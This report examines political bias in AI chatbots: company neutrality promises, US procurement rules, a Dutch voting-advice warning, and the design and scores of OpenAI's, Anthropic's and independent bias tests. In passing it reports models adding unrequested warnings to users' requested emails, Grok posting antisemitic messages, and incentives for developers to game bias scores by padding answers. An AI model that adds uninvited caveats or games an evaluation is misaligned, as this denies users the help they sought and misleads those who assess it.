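| OpenAI | Never use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose | Aim |
| OpenAI | Present the strongest arguments for each significant position | Treatment |
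| OpenAI | Withhold nothing that would materially change what a user understands | Effect on understanding |
| Anthropic | Do not try to influence views on sensitive topics | Aim |
| Anthropic | Make the best case for most viewpoints on request | Treatment |
| Anthropic | Avoid rhetoric that could unduly alter political views | Effect on opinions |

Google, Meta and xAI make similar promises in fewer words. Google has said that its Gemini app offers several viewpoints on contested subjects unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left, and that it wanted to remove the bias so that Llama could present both sides of a contentious issue. Unlike Google's promise, which concerns how Gemini treats different viewpoints, Meta's concerns any political leaning in the answers, whatever its cause.

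xAI, Elon Musk's company, has published system prompts for its assistant Grok, so outsiders can read some of its aims directly. In July 2025 one instruction told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI removed the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages.

### How a written promise reaches the model

To put its published statements into practice, Anthropic mainly uses what it calls character training, a form of post-training in which answers earn a higher reward the more closely they match a written trait. Under the even-handed traits, an answer that set out the cases for and against rent caps would earn a higher reward than one that called them a disgrace. After many rounds, the model tends to answer even-handedly even when it isn't shown the trait.

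During training, the reward depends on the text of the answer, and nobody measures how the answer affects users' views. So even for the trait about altering people's political views, the reward reflects a judgement about which wordings seem likely to alter them. That judgement could penalise a vivid phrase that changes nobody's views, or reward a calm paragraph that shifts many people's views in the same direction. A developer would need to run trials with users to find out.

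The second method is the system prompt. Anthropic put its ideal behaviours into the prompt for its own Claude app. A developer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, whereas retraining takes much longer. However, Anthropic warns that Claude may still depart from the prompt.

OpenAI has explained why its models can fail to follow its written guidelines. Training may lag behind the guidelines or accidentally teach something contrary to them, and it can't cover every situation users create. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI says it treats accidentally training a model to go against the guidelines as a serious bug. Any of these problems could lead a company with neutral aims to produce an assistant that leans politically.

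The promises also apply mainly to the companies' own apps. Businesses that build services on Claude do not have to follow Anthropic's political standards, and may configure the model to reflect their own values within Anthropic's usage policy. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model says no and argues against it. OpenAI counts this as correct behaviour, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A person could therefore get a balanced answer in ChatGPT and a one-sided answer from the same model on another website, without OpenAI breaking any promise.

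### The American rule on intentions

Companies make these promises under political pressure. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, describes bias complaints as a business risk for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, partly because of new rules on what the US government may buy.

President Trump introduced those rules on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order is meant to keep agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", among which it lists diversity, equity and inclusion (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). It applies only to federal purchases, so it doesn't bind companies that sell nothing to the government.

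The budget office's December 2025 guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the order's two principles and explains how to apply them. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools. Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into models' outputs unless the user's prompt called for those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

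Whether a model meets the truth-seeking requirement depends on its answers, regardless of what the developer intended, but at least the second sentence of the ideological neutrality requirement concerns the developer's intent.

Under Vought's memo, agencies are to enforce the principles mainly through paperwork. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and its risks, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies that want more assurance can ask about system prompts, training, content filters and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. They can also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts, but should avoid demanding trade secrets such as model weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Despite the order's title, Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance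 against "woke" AI* (2025) found that the guidance reads like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts.

The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, defines ideological neutrality much as the executive order does, including the word "intentionally". But the contract clause attached to the letter is stricter. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the contractor must ensure that default responses "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint".

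That part of the sentence applies regardless of intention. The contractor must test for systematic bias and fix, at its own expense, any that the government finds. If it fails to fix the bias in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or use other remedies, including termination. The letter excludes the department's management and operating contracts, which cover its national laboratories, until further guidance.

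The clause's wording causes two problems. First, "disadvantage" could refer to the answers or to their effects. In the invented town where 70% of people supported a policy, a balanced answer lowered support by two points, and a supporter could say that it disadvantaged her view. The department probably doesn't mean this, since the tests it mentions compare answers. Second, the clause protects "any" viewpoint, with no exception for false ones. An accurate answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages the view that they do. The contractor has also promised truth-seeking, and the clause doesn't specify whether that or neutrality takes priority.

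### What an intent rule catches and what it misses

A rule against intentional political bias covers the clearest abuses. A developer breaks it by instructing a model to praise one party, rewarding partisan answers in training, or deleting one side's publications from the training text for political reasons. These acts leave traces in prompts, guidelines and emails, and a company can avoid them without deciding where the political centre lies. It also seems fair to punish people only for what they meant to do.

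But it misses a leaning that comes from the training text or from the many small judgements of people who rate answers. Suppose a model describes tax cuts more warmly than tax rises, but the company did not intentionally encode the difference. If the company's own tests reveal it and the company does nothing, a strict intent rule would still excuse the company, because knowing about a slant is not the same as intending it. Such a rule would even give companies a reason not to run the tests. The memo reduces that problem by letting agencies ask for test results.

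An intent rule can also cover deliberate choices that many people would approve of. To remove an accidental leaning, a developer must deliberately train the model to answer political questions differently, and someone has to decide which answers are better. OpenAI's instruction that the model should call slavery wrong and Anthropic's trait about respecting traditional values are both intentional moral judgements, though officials are unlikely to object to either. A developer that trains its model to avoid demeaning minorities may consider this basic fairness, while an official who considers it part of a diversity agenda calls it ideology, and the rule provides no way to decide who is right.

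Employment law has dealt with the same distinction for decades. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma for jobs that did not need one. The requirement excluded black applicants far more often than white ones, and the Court held it unlawful even without proof that the company intended to discriminate. Employers could defend such a requirement by showing that it related to the job. A result-based rule for assistants would need a similar defence for answers that favour one side only because the facts do.

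### The Dutch warning about voting advice

The Dutch Data Protection Authority took the result-based approach in October 2025, shortly before a general election. Dutch voters commonly use online voting aids, which ask for their positions on a list of policies and match the answers to the parties' programmes. To find out whether chatbots could do the same job, the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat positions that fitted particular parties and checked which party each chatbot recommended. It used two established voting aids for comparison.

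In 56% of cases, the chatbots ranked first either the radical-right PVV or GroenLinks–PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. Some other parties hardly ever came first, even when the positions given to the chatbots matched theirs. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) report in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"* that the authority called the chatbots "unreliable and clearly biased".

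The complaint holds even if nobody intended this. When a voter whose positions match a small Christian party asks a chatbot which party fits her and it names another, she is equally badly advised whether the cause is a shortage of text about small parties or an engineer's dislike of them. The authority could also judge these answers more easily than someone could judge an essay on rent caps, because a matching task has something close to a correct answer.

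A left–right test, such as one that pairs prompts written from each side, could also miss this pattern. The two favoured parties are on opposite sides, so a chatbot that sent left-leaning voters to one and right-leaning voters to the other might look balanced while putting smaller and more central parties at a disadvantage. Tests built around American politics, with its two large parties, may not work well for a parliament with fifteen parties.

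The authority measured advice but not votes, and its legal argument goes further than this evidence. It argues that such advice may violate the European Union's AI Act, which requires makers of the most powerful models to reduce "systemic risks", including negative effects on society as a whole. Because this standard concerns effects, applying it would require some evidence, or at least a reasoned estimate, of how the advice affects an election. The authority passed its findings to the European Commission, which enforces these rules.

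### The free-expression objection

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who work at a think tank called The Future of Free Speech, object to both governments. They argue that officials in Washington and The Hague both complain that chatbots don't produce the political content the officials think they should. Europeans read partisan newspapers and watch partisan talk shows that tell them how to vote, and the law doesn't require those to be neutral. They also doubt that anyone can measure neutrality neutrally. They think terms such as "systemic risk" are so vague that a less liberal government could use them against its critics. They point to a Turkish court that partly blocked Grok in July 2025 over content it considered insulting to President Erdoğan, to the country's founder and to religious values. They would prefer many different models, including open ones that anybody can adapt, to one official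 definition of balance.

The American government can reply that it is a customer. Vought's memo does not regulate how private citizens use AI, and an agency may decide what tools its own staff use. There is also a good argument for neutrality in that setting, because if an agency uses an assistant to summarise public comments on a proposed rule, the people who wrote them can't opt out or switch to a rival. But vendors may find it cheaper to train one model for all their customers than a separate one for the government, so a purchasing rule could change the answers everybody gets.

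Readers usually know a newspaper's politics, but a voter who asks a chatbot which party matches her views expects a real match, and cannot easily see that the chatbot recommends the same two parties to most people. The Dutch authority's public warning gives her that information without forbidding anything. The comparison with newspapers is therefore a weak objection to the warning, though a stronger one to penalties under the AI Act.

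The danger of political misuse depends a good deal on how much a rule leaves to an official's judgement. Anyone can repeat a test of whether a voting aid names the party that best matches a user's answers. The phrases "negative effects on society as a whole" and "ideological judgments" leave far more room for an official's own politics. A rule about intention offers no protection if the official also decides what counts as ideology.

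Offering many models also helps only people who know which way each one leans. The exception in the American order partly reflects this, because it seems to let a vendor sell a model with a political viewpoint if users can readily find out about it. But a company can disclose only the leanings it knows about, and the developers of the four chatbots may not have known that theirs favoured two Dutch parties until someone tested the chatbots.

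## What developers' bias tests show

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias and have published enough about their methods for outsiders to interpret the scores. Each company gives a model a set of political prompts and has a model grade the answers, with no users taking part.

### OpenAI's five wordings

For its October 2025 evaluation, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. The topics came from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural arguments about subjects such as parenting and gender roles. Each topic has five questions: a neutral one, a mildly slanted one from each side, and an emotionally charged one from each side. In the set about the Mexican border, for example, the neutral question asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question asks why the country funds "racist border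 militarization" while children die. The charged conservative question describes an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

OpenAI also wrote reference answers showing what an objective reply would look like, and used them to refine its grading instructions. The grader was GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. It checked each answer for the five kinds of bias OpenAI had defined, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, and scored it from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

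Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. These scores are averages, so 0.1 could mean that one answer in ten is thoroughly biased or that every answer is slightly biased. OpenAI describes the bias as both infrequent and mild. Even the reference answers didn't score zero, so the bias that a model could have avoided may have fallen by more than 30%.

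The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias on charged ones. Biased answers mostly expressed opinions, covered one side more than the other, or amplified the user's emotional language. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative questions did. This may be because the models lean left, since a left-leaning model would probably go along with an angry liberal more readily than with an angry conservative. But the liberal and conservative questions were not exact counterparts, and if OpenAI happened to write angrier liberal ones, those could have biased the answers more even in a model with no leaning.

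The overall score also doesn't show the direction of a model's bias. One model might agree with every angry user, whatever the user's politics, while another sides with the left every time, and both could average 0.1. If equal numbers of liberals and conservatives used the first model, it would push the two groups further apart without much changing the overall balance of opinion. The second would push everyone to the left.

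Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines "bias" and instead targets particular behaviours, such as acting as if the model had political opinions. The first objection is a little harsh, because the five kinds of bias serve as a working definition. The second matters more here, because a developer could lower its model's score a good deal by making it sound less opinionated, and readers might still reach the same conclusions.

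### What "under 0.01%" includes

OpenAI applied the same grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses, including those about code, recipes, homework and holiday plans, show signs of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions. It doesn't state what score counts as a sign of bias.

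Calculating the rate among political answers requires knowing what share of all answers are political. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give that share, but Anthropic has published figures for its own app in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analyses 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

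Suppose ChatGPT had the same mix, with one response per conversation. If 0.01% of all its responses were biased, that could mean bias in one in 575 of its political answers, in one in 51 of its answers about elections, or in every answer to people who asked how to vote. OpenAI's estimate is an upper limit and the true rate may be much lower, but the estimate alone doesn't rule out serious bias in a small and important category.

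The number of people affected could still be large. If each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 received ten responses a week, 0.01% of them would be 700,000 responses a week. The share of political questions also rises when they matter most, so an estimate from an ordinary week would probably be too low for the week of an election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting.

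### Anthropic's paired prompts

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that uses paired prompts and compares the two answers. It covers 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task, including arguing a case, writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence and telling a funny story. It has one pair of prompts for each combination of topic and task, or 1,350 pairs in total.

Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, describe the grading. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. It compares arguments by their evidence and persuasiveness, stories by their originality and craft, and explanations by their coverage, clarity and accuracy. Like any language model, it assigns a probability to each possible verdict before picking one. A pair passes if "similarly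 helpful" gets a probability of at least about one half, and the even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

Two more measures are based on individual answers. "Opposing perspectives" is the percentage of answers with substantial caveats or counterarguments, and the other is the percentage of refusals.

| Reported | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
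| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

Anthropic treats the differences among the top four models of November 2025 as too small to matter. The gap between them and GPT-5 may partly reflect how Anthropic set up the models. It ran Claude with the system prompt from its own app, which tells Claude to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic notes that system prompts can change the results noticeably, so ChatGPT might have scored differently from GPT-5's 89%.

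In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, which Anthropic corrected from 28%. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, compared with 9% for Llama 4 and almost none for Grok 4. Acknowledging opposing views more often is not always better, because counterarguments help a student who asks for an overview of rent caps, but a campaigner who asks for a persuasive leaflet may have to delete them.

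Like OpenAI's score, the even-handedness percentage doesn't show which side a model favors. With 1,350 pairs, a score of 95% means that about 68 pairs failed. If the left-wing request got the better answer in all 68, the model leans left, but if each side got the better answer in 34, the model was merely inconsistent. Anthropic released the test publicly, so anyone who runs it can use the grader's verdicts to count how many failures favored each side.

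One outside check suggests that the direction of a model's bias matters. Anthropic asked three organisations to assess how Claude handles political subjects. According to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026), one of them, the Foundation for American Innovation, found that Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions. Sonnet 4.5 is also the model that scored 94%, and both results can be right. If it had added caveats to 50% of its right-wing arguments and 20% of its left-wing ones, the average would be 35%, which is its published figure for opposing perspectives. The average would be the same if it had added caveats to 35% of the arguments on each side.

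### Can a model grade its own kind?

Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers in Anthropic's test, and GPT-5 thinking did the same in OpenAI's. A model that acquired a political leaning in training may also have acquired a matching standard of fairness, and would then rate its own slanted answers as fair.

Anthropic checked Sonnet 4.5's grading on a subsample of 250 prompts with two other graders. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about whether a pair was even-handed 94% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also rated Gemini and Grok slightly higher than itself, so it wasn't simply favouring its own answers.

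Agreement of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, it comes to (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Anthropic reports 0.55 for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 for the two Claude models. Anthropic calls this moderate agreement and considers the human figure a better yardstick.

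But graders can agree and all be wrong. Developers train their models on much the same kinds of text, so models from different companies may overlook the same slant. People may agree less often because conservatives and liberals notice different things, and if so, some of their disagreement is useful information about the answers. Ratings by people from both parties would therefore test the scores better than ratings by another model.

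The graders also applied different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic examined the disputed pairs by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was only a remark that the issue was complex, not what the user had asked for. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Sonnet 4.5 failed both kinds of pair. Its stricter standard seems right, since a campaigner who gets the weaker essay has received less help than one who gets the stronger essay.

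### The 2026 scores

In April, Anthropic (2026) reported scores close to those from November 2025. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as "slightly more even-handed on political prompts" than Opus 5. The 99% scores followed in October. Financial Express also reports that the new models refuse fewer political requests.

If Anthropic used the same 1,350 pairs and the same grader, about 14 pairs failed at 99%, down from about 68 at 95%. That would be a real improvement, but it isn't clear that the conditions were the same. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website, looked at five of Anthropic's pages and found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the new scores. The site also ran a small test with graders from outside Anthropic,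 in which Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each passed between 34 and 36 of 36 pairs. The test's margins of error reach down to 82%, so the result is compatible with Anthropic's 99% but also with a much lower score.

A score of 99% also depends on how strict the test is. Anthropic says that fewer models would pass if it compared answers on more dimensions, but that comparing only their length would miss subtle differences in wording, so it chose a level of strictness in between. Its models now pass nearly every pair, so the test hardly separates a good model from a slightly better one. A harder test might show the difference.

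An answer can also pass a bias test without being useful. The Future of Free Speech and the Collective Intelligence Project, the other two organisations that assessed Claude, found that it rarely refused requests but sometimes added unrequested warnings or counterarguments, for instance in an email meant to support a cause. A model that did this equally to both sides could still score 99%.

OpenAI's public account has changed less. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, refers to the 2025 evaluation and contains no new scores. By then the company had moved on to its GPT-6 models, so the 2025 scores are for earlier models.

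OpenAI's 2025 evaluation also left out answers that rely on web search, because separate systems find and select the sources. This reasonably kept the test simple, but many people want current information about politics. In a 2026 study described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the research and design studio Convovo asked models to choose candidates in nearly 500 races. OpenAI's model more often searched for positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for those on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. OpenAI's model also looked up Democratic candidates more often and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents.

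OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its interface for software developers and demanded a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. That is a good answer to the headline figure but a weaker one on the searches, because a model can summarise its sources fairly and still give a lopsided answer if it looked up only one candidate.

### Equal service and unequal effects

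Anthropic's score shows that people on opposite sides who make matching requests usually get similarly good help. A model that scores 66%, by contrast, gives one side or the other worse help in about a third of pairs. But an assistant's effect on opinion also depends on who asks, who reads the answers and how long people talk to it, so a model could score 100% and still move opinion in one direction.

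Suppose a city is about to vote on a rent cap. Nine hundred tenants ask an assistant for a letter to their neighbours in favour of the cap, and a hundred landlords ask for a letter against it. The assistant writes equally good letters for everyone, and one letter in ten changes one neighbour's mind. Ninety people move towards the cap and ten move away from it, for a net gain of 80 supporters. A paired test would miss this shift because it compares one request from each side. The assistant's effect again depends on the baseline, since it added nothing if the tenants would have written equally effective letters anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that it gave every topic equal weight and suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to topics the public cares about. That would not correct for unequal numbers of people on the two sides.

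Two essays on rent caps can also look equally persuasive to a grader but have different effects, because the grader doesn't know which arguments readers have already heard. If a thousand undecided tenants read each essay, the one in favour might persuade 30 of them and the one against 60, even if the two match in evidence, structure and style.

Anthropic's grader looks for similarly strong evidence on both sides, but on some topics the research clearly favours one side. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that models that focus on accuracy can seem biased when the facts favour one side. A pair of essays that reflects the evidence accurately may therefore fail the test, and a developer that wanted a higher score would have a reason to pad the weaker case. Padding would make the essays look fairer but leave readers less well informed.

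Neutral answers could also inadvertently reinforce the status quo, according to an article from Stanford's business school. This might happen because people who want a new law need a majority to support it, while opponents often need only enough people to remain undecided. If an assistant persuades equal numbers on both sides that the question is complicated, the campaign for change loses more.

Long conversations are another gap. Anthropic's test grades one reply to one short prompt, which Anthropic lists as a limitation. If a model gave way on one disputed point in ten when arguing with a left-wing user, and on one in twenty with a right-wing user, nobody would notice the difference in a single reply. After forty disputed points, though, it would have conceded four to the first user and two to the second. OpenAI's finding about charged liberal questions gives some reason to think this could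 happen in practice, since people who argue at length often become heated.

Assistants can also remember earlier conversations, and a test that starts afresh each time can't show how that memory affects answers. For *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had people ask the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory on and off. They report that, before the midterms, memory moved the answers towards the user's own side by 0.10 standard deviations, a small fraction of the usual spread between answers. A week after the vote, the shift was 0.08, which could be due to chance. These results are preliminary, and AI models graded the answers. If the effect is real, Democrats and Republicans would get slightly different answers to the same question.

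The same audit found that ChatGPT's answers changed after the election. Before the vote, it recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to people who named a priority and asked whom to vote for. Afterwards, when people asked whom they should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, most often a Democrat. The researchers can't tell whether the date or the past tense caused the change, but a developer that tested only the first wording would have missed it.

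A tester also has to recognise a question as political before including it. OpenAI partly addressed this by including everyday questions such as "Are young moms happy?" But a tester might not think to include a tenant's question about what she can do after a 15% rent increase. An assistant might suggest checking the lease, negotiating and joining a tenants' association. This is sensible advice, and few people would call it political. If it leads thousands of tenants to join associations that campaign for rent caps, it may affect housing policy more than any essay on the subject. A tester who saw the tenant's question as political could pair it with a landlord's question about rising costs.

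Topic lists built around national politics may miss local contests in the same way. During the 2026 midterms, Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. A voter who has never heard of either candidate for county judge knows little that could counter a slanted answer.

### Why developers test answers

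OpenAI wanted a test closer to real use than the multiple-choice questionnaires that researchers often give to models, which cover few of the things users ask for and can miss bias in framing or emphasis. Anthropic automated its test because grading thousands of prompts by hand would take too much labour. It also argues, on principle, that an assistant that argues more persuasively for one side fails to respect the user's independence. On that view, unequal treatment is wrong even if no user changes their mind. These are good reasons to test answers this way, but neither company discusses measuring users' opinions as an alternative in its announcement.

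Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* suggests a more direct reason to judge conduct, which is that an action's intent and impact are both hard to measure. Conduct is also cheaper and quicker to test. A developer can run an answer test on every new version before releasing it, while a trial requires recruiting people and often waiting to see whether a shift lasts. Developers also control what their assistants write but not how many tenants and landlords ask for letters, so it would be odd to blame them for the imbalance.

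That defence applies better to the rent letters than to the two essays. The developer chose how its assistant argues, and a trial with a few thousand readers could show whether one essay persuades twice as many people as the other.

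## What independent studies find in the answers

Researchers outside the companies have looked for political leanings in models by giving them political questionnaires, asking the public whether their answers look slanted, comparing how much opposing groups approve of the same answer, and applying standards that experts wrote. Each method has to define which score or answer counts as having no leaning, and studies that seem to disagree about a model often disagree about that definition.

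### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model an online political test designed for people. The model rates how strongly it agrees with statements, such as that the government should tax the rich more. Its answers determine its position on a scale from left to right and, in some tests, on a second scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In a widely cited study published in 2024, David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand gave 11 tests to 24 conversational models, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre.

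Zero on such a test is the midpoint of its scale, which depends on the statements its writers chose. If many of them concern public healthcare, a typical British Conservative may score to the left of a typical American one. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models told to answer as centrists gave much the same answers as models given no such instruction, yet scoring their answers statement by statement put them in the libertarian-left part of the chart. Either the models learned an odd version of centrism or the test's midpoint is in an odd place, and the score can't show which.

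Small changes in procedure can also reverse a result. Motoki et al. (2023) reported that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. But according to AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Colin Fraser found that the American result depended on whether the prompt asked first about the average Democrat or the average Republican. When he reversed the order, ChatGPT's own answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time.

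Paul Röttger and colleagues raised a broader objection in a 2024 study of the Political Compass, one of the most popular tests. Researchers usually had to order models to pick one of its options. Röttger's group found that models answered differently when nobody forced them to choose, that their answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice, and that rephrasing the prompt could change them. According to the Hoover Institution, his co-author Valentina Pyatkin showed at a March 2025 conference that many leading models gave ambivalent answers or refused to answer unless the prompt ordered them to reply or warned of consequences.

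A model that refuses to answer a political quiz gets no score, although its answers to ordinary questions may still lean politically. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer when researchers quizzed seven chatbots for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*. In a later report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) accepted part of the criticism. He granted that forcing a model to choose doesn't reflect how people typically use one, and instead combined four methods into a single score.

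*Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open answers from ten models and found that multiple-choice answers were more consistent across repeated runs. Changing the terms in a question, as one might by replacing "estate tax" with "death tax", affected multiple-choice answers more than open ones in nine of the ten models. Changing the question's premises had more effect on open answers in eight of them. So a researcher can get consistent results from a questionnaire and still learn little about how the model would handle a user's question that assumes a doubtful claim.

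In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting aid, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. Each model's answers can therefore be compared with the positions of real parties instead of an abstract midpoint. He also had models vote on actual referendum proposals, so their abstract answers can be compared with concrete decisions.

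The left-of-centre pattern in questionnaires did not carry over to the referendums, where the models agreed most with Die Mitte (centre) and the FDP (centre-right) rather than with the Social Democrats and the Greens. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. Barmettler interprets this as an aversion to change, which a left–right score would miss. His result shows that one can't infer a model's advice on a particular law from its score on a political test. The questionnaire could still be right, since plenty of people also hold progressive principles and vote cautiously.

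### What the public sees in the answers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford used the public's judgment as the standard for whether AI answers were politically neutral. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies, then showed people anonymous answers and asked which way each one leaned (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). In total, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, comparing the answers head to head (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*).

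On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from xAI came second, although Elon Musk had promoted them as an alternative to left-leaning AI. Google's and DeepSeek's models had average ratings statistically indistinguishable from neutral, but an average near zero can still include leanings on particular subjects. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reports that Gemini 2.5 showed no slant on 21 topics, a left-wing slant on six and a right-wing one on three.

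The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive evidence here. People tend to see their own side's views as reasonable and moderate, so one would expect Democrats to overlook a slant in their favour, but they mostly noticed it. For example, an answer from one of Alibaba's models supported abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder.

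When the researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance, people saw less slant, rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". It is unclear how much the content improved, because readers may take such words as a sign of fairness without checking whether the answer argues both sides equally well.

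Ratings of this kind capture only the slant that people notice. A reader who has never heard the argument that rent caps may harm newcomers won't notice when an answer leaves it out. According to Harrison, Hall also acknowledges that people may see a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as biased. The study therefore works best on questions of value, such as the death penalty.

### The same questions in thirty words

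In June 2026 the Washington Post put questions from that study to newer models, which had to answer in no more than 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter sorted the answers by whether they gave only a left-leaning position, only a right-leaning one, or both. Answers that gave both counted as balanced.

GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in all its other answers. Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Grok 4.3 was the most divided, with only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, only right-leaning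 arguments in 33% and both in 27%, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). OpenAI and Google each said they could not reproduce the Post's findings.

The thirty-word limit was a weakness, because it left little room for two arguments. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a repeat of the test with the Post's instructions removed step by step. Removing the word limit lowered GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers from about 80% to 62%. The instructions also asked for 9th-grade language and called the answer an "essay", and removing all of them lowered the share to 34%.

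The writer then dropped questions on which few people in a party held the position the Post had assigned to that party. One asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and most Republicans would not say yes. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 15.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

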